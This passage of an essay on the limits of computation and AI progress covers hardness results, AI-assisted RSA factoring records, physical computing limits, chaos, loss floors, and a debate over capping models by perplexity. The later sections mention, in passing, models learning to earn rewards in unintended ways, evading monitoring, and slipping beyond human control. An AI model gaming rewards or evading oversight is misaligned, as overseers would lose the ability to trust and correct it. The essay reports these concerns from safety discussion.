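One of these problems is like splitting a school class between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. Tossing a coin for each child separates half of these pairs on average. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Researchers had already shown that if Khot was right, guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard. In that case, if P also differs from NP, no person or machine will ever have a quick method that guarantees 88% for classes of any size. This would be a firm ceiling only on what a quick method can guarantee in the worst case, and a solver may do much better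 on ordinary classes. Even a perfect solver, though, could separate at most about 14% more pairs than the method from the 1990s.

Other problems don't have such a good approximation. The closest vector problem is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target, which is hard when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model proved that, in the worst case, even a rough answer is hard to find, with a permitted error that grows as a power of the number of dimensions. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists this among ten significant problems that the model solved. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof doesn't need anything like the Unique Games Conjecture.

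### A limit that turned out to be false

On 26 October 2026, less than three weeks after the Unique Games proof, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved another supposed limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026)). According to the hypothesis, the worst cases of 3-SAT take exponential time, so each extra variable (each speaker, in the conference example) multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it more than 25 years ago, and researchers relied on it in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems had no fast solution.

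OpenAI's model found a method for solving 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every combination. The model's method is still too slow to put 3-SAT in P, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, so it leaves open whether P differs from NP. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by The Standard, Williams said that the result was theoretical but might lead to much more efficient computing.

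Paturi was surprised, while Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). Researchers had mistaken the limit of known methods for a limit on all methods. The belief that P differs from NP is more cautious, since it could be true even though the hypothesis is false. But the 88% ceiling depends on that belief, which also rests largely on decades of failure to find a quick method.

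### The factoring records

Gwern's replies apply less well to factoring, because a nearly correct answer is useless and typical cases are hard. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty, since two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but take an enormous amount of work to recover from their product.

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits, since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's AI agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

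For numbers of this size, the work needed by the best known method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to be factored. This gives the following estimates:

| Length of the number | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 times |
| 896 bits | 7 times |
| 1,024 bits | 200 times |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion times |

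The agents therefore completed a task about seven times as large as the old record, which supports Gwern's claim that better software and more hardware matter. But the number they factored was only 8% longer. This step may still have large consequences. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips. Factoring one would take about 30 times as much work as the new record.

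Breaking the 2,048-bit keys in common use would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. Tuning the same software could not make up that difference, so it would require a new method or a new kind of machine. Fox notes that quantum computers offer an efficient way to factor large numbers. A fast method for ordinary computers might also exist, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard, even assuming that P differs from NP.

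## Upper bounds from physics, data and unpredictability

If nobody finds a better method of factoring, breaking longer encryption keys will take more computing, and physics limits how much computing anyone can do. That limit is extremely far beyond what today's computers can do. On many problems, a lack of information would stop a machine long before it reached that limit.

### Energy and matter

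In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 becomes 0 in either case, so the memory no longer records which it was. That lost distinction has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. The minimum heat is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would be enough for

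20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

Comparing this with brains and chips requires a guess at how many bits each step of arithmetic erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes about 10. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. Combined with Erdil's figures for the brain and the H100 chip, that gives:

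| | Operations per joule | Shortfall from Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 3 × 10¹⁹ | none |
| Human brain (Erdil's estimate) | 5 × 10¹³ | 600,000 times |
| Chips in 2025 (Forethought's estimate) | 10¹³ | 3 million times |
| Nvidia's H100 (Erdil's figures) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 20 million times |

The estimate for the brain is the least certain. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, which would put the brain between 6,000 and 60 million times below the limit.

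Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a reversible computer, which erases nothing because it keeps enough information to run every step backwards. Engineers haven't yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Reversible computers would still face a limit on speed. In quantum mechanics, the less energy a system has, the longer it takes to change from one state into a clearly different one. Hans Bremermann combined this with E = mc² in 1962 and concluded that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem and got a figure four times as high, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He also calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store about 10³¹ bits.

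Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to use all the energy in its mass, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases. It would reach about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a small piece of the Big Bang. Nobody knows how to build anything like it, so it sets a theoretical ceiling rather than a practical one.

Erdil estimates that such a machine would be about 5 × 10³⁵ times as fast as a brain. But if each extra speaker doubled the work of scheduling the conference, even that machine could fit in only about 119 more speakers than a brain could in the same time.

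### How much room is left for AI

Forethought tries to estimate how far AI could improve before physics got in the way. It measures improvement in effective compute, the amount of computing that developers would need to get the same result with today's methods. The estimate has three parts, each in factors of ten:

| Source of improvement | Factors of ten | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | AI can learn far more efficiently than a person does |
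| Better chips | about 6 | Chips approach Landauer's limit |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |
| More chips, powered from space | another 9 | Solar panels in space capture all the Sun's output |

The total is about 23 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all of the Sun's energy. With the current type of chip, the second row would be only about 2.

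The software figure is the most speculative. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of learning takes a human brain about 10²⁴ operations, and it expected training a future GPT-6 to take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the AI would be 100,000 times less efficient than the person, so software could improve by at least five factors of ten. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 factors because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't produce the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

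Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (December 2026), a Chinese news report. This changes the first step, because by Forethought's reasoning those models were at most 100 times less efficient than a person. Better software could then improve efficiency by 6 to 12 factors of ten, though this still treats an operation in a chip and one in a brain as equally useful.

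Even the lower total would be an enormous increase in computing. Forethought doesn't estimate how much ability this would produce, and it leaves out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could stop progress much sooner. Ord likewise warned that improvement could stall far below the physical limits.

### Why extra precision buys so little time

One simple rule is to multiply a number by ten and drop the whole-number part, which turns 0.582031… into 0.82031…. Each repetition moves the digits one place to the left, so someone who knows only the first six digits knows nothing about the number after six repetitions. The rule involves no chance, but predicting 100 repetitions ahead would require at least 100 digits. Physicists call a system chaotic if small errors grow exponentially in this way.

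The weather is the best-known example. If errors in a forecast double every two days, an improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by

2 days × log₂(improvement in precision).

When errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about forty days, and extending it by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. A better forecaster could still correct mistakes in the theory or make more use of existing measurements, but couldn't work out all the digits missing from those measurements by reasoning alone.

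In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might be even less predictable than a fixed doubling time for errors would imply. With a fixed doubling time, better measurements always make it possible to forecast somewhat further ahead. But errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger and larger swirls until they change the storms on a weather map.

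Suppose the last stage of this spread, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days. In the theory of turbulence that Lorenz used, each halving of size makes a stage about 0.63 times as long. The total time is then

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Measuring smaller swirls adds more stages, but the stages get shorter so quickly that their total length never passes two weeks. Walsh's series of shrinking gains had a ceiling for the same reason. Lorenz himself calculated limits of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The argument depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small swirls, and some divisions would give no fixed limit.

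AI Impacts uses pinball to make a similar point in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). When a ball hits a round bumper slightly off the expected spot, it leaves at a different angle, and the error grows on the way to the next bumper. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error by five. If you knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces would be

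5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres,

which is nearly the width of the ball. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would buy about four more bounces.

### Steering instead of predicting

Someone who can keep correcting a system needs a forecast that lasts only until the next correction. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim again, instead of predicting 12 bounces ahead. Stopping the ball removes the error that had built up. Spacecraft navigators similarly correct a probe's course on the way to another planet.

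A capable agent can also choose to rely on things that are easier to predict. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with one zero it keeps on average 2.7% of the money bet. After a million separate £1 bets on red or black, it can expect to be about £27,000 ahead, give or take £1,000 or £2,000. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

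This reply is strong wherever the agent has something like a flipper, but it doesn't have one for a hurricane. A tiny push might prevent a storm, just as a tiny disturbance can start one, but working out which push to make requires the same long forecast that chaos rules out. The agent could wait until the effects are easier to predict, but then it would have to push much harder.

Steering is also harder when someone else is trying to steer the other way, as in a war. So chaos limits what even the best possible forecaster can predict, but its effect on what an agent can achieve depends on how often the agent can intervene and how much force it can use. (It doesn't explain why AI systems have only drawn level with professional forecasters, because nobody has measured how much of their remaining error comes from chaos.)

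### The floor on text prediction

A language model also makes forecasts, by assigning a probability to every possible next token given part of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as the roll of a fair die.

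The loss can't reach zero on ordinary text, because people write things that nobody could have foreseen. If a text is simply a list of fair die rolls, even the best possible model gives each number a probability of one-sixth, and its loss is ln 6, or 1.79. In general,

loss = entropy of the text + avoidable error

where the entropy is the irreducible error. The Brier score splits in the same way.

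Nobody can calculate the entropy of human writing directly, so researchers estimate it by watching how the loss falls as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable values and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

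An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of about 1.85, so the shortage of data alone would keep it above the floor. Halving both avoidable terms would take about 8 times as many adjustable values and 12 times as much text, and therefore roughly 90 times as much computing.

The floor of 1.69 is a fairly uncertain extrapolation. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024, they got 1.82, which removes about a third of the apparent room for improvement for a model like Chinchilla.

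### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for loss, also called log-perplexity, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, the models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (These figures are below the Chinchilla floor because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code, which is much easier to predict than general text. Each collection of text has its own floor.)

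Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that AI companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He didn't specify the first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

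In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit (2026), they worry that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers intended, could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. People would choose this ceiling, and it could be far below any that nature imposes. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

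Perplexity is a strange measure of AI's lead over people, though. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at guessing the next token in ordinary text, so by this measure AI was already superhuman when it still struggled with school mathematics.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

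| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points in ability. A limit on loss would have ruled out GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could train a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. He worries too that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a model that practises on badly designed tasks can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Besides loss, he would track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

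Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress must have come from something other than lower perplexity. Ord worries that the curve's shape may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

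### Why the floor isn't a ceiling on ability

These figures show that ability can rise a long way while perplexity stays the same, so ability could keep rising after perplexity reaches its floor.

Perplexity is also an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with hard problems. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a difficult question. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, its loss falls by only 0.00005. Pachocki expects something similar near the floor, with smaller gains in perplexity corresponding to larger gains in intelligence.

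A model at the floor might also have to be far more capable than the people who wrote the text. For example, a web page might list a 2,048-bit number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicted them from the number would have to factor it. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar example in 2023. In theory, the primes add nothing to the page's entropy once the number is known, so the floor assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Any practical model may have to stay well above it.

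A model that predicts human writing perfectly must also predict human mistakes. If most people answer a question wrongly, the best predictor gives the wrong answer a high probability. Someone who wants the right answer has to train or instruct the model differently, and low perplexity doesn't guarantee that this will work.

### Waiting for experiments

A model can read everything written about a disease and still lack a fact that nobody has discovered. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) that such gaps in knowledge will limit AI more than its reasoning does. Mathematics and coding give fast, clear feedback, but curing cancer requires experiments on living things that can take years to respond. Mukunda thinks intelligence may improve the success rate of such experiments but can't remove the wait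 for results.

He also points out that the scientists at Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the cost of building the first atomic bomb, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. But work can be essential even if it makes up a small share of the cost. Mukunda himself quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, as saying that there would have been no bomb without the scientists.

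Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted much of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". One of his examples is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but not enough accelerator data to choose between them. Even so, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

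Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require researchers to spend much less time on experiments as well as on thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for results. Even instant thinking would only reduce it to six years. To finish in one year, researchers would also have to cut the waiting by at least five-sixths.

Better reasoning can sometimes do that. Imagine that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that mixing compounds doesn't change their effects. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. A cleverer researcher numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the matching digit of the right compound's number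 is 1, and otherwise it is 0. All ten tests can run at once, so if each takes a week, the researcher finds the compound in one week instead of about ten years.

But no researcher, however intelligent, could guarantee finding the right one of 1,000 compounds with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine results have only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. And if each test took five years, the answer would still take at least five years. Reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but the experiments must still provide enough information to identify the answer, and reasoning can't always make them faster.

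How much greater problem-solving ability would help in practice depends on how many discoveries people could still make from data they already have. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Pachocki similarly notes that AI researchers have overlooked simple insights for years, even though their field relies on experiments. Nobody knows how common such oversights are. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding technology back.

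AI research is the best current test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. AI experiments run on computers, and many finish within hours or days, whereas a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years can't be sped up in the same way.
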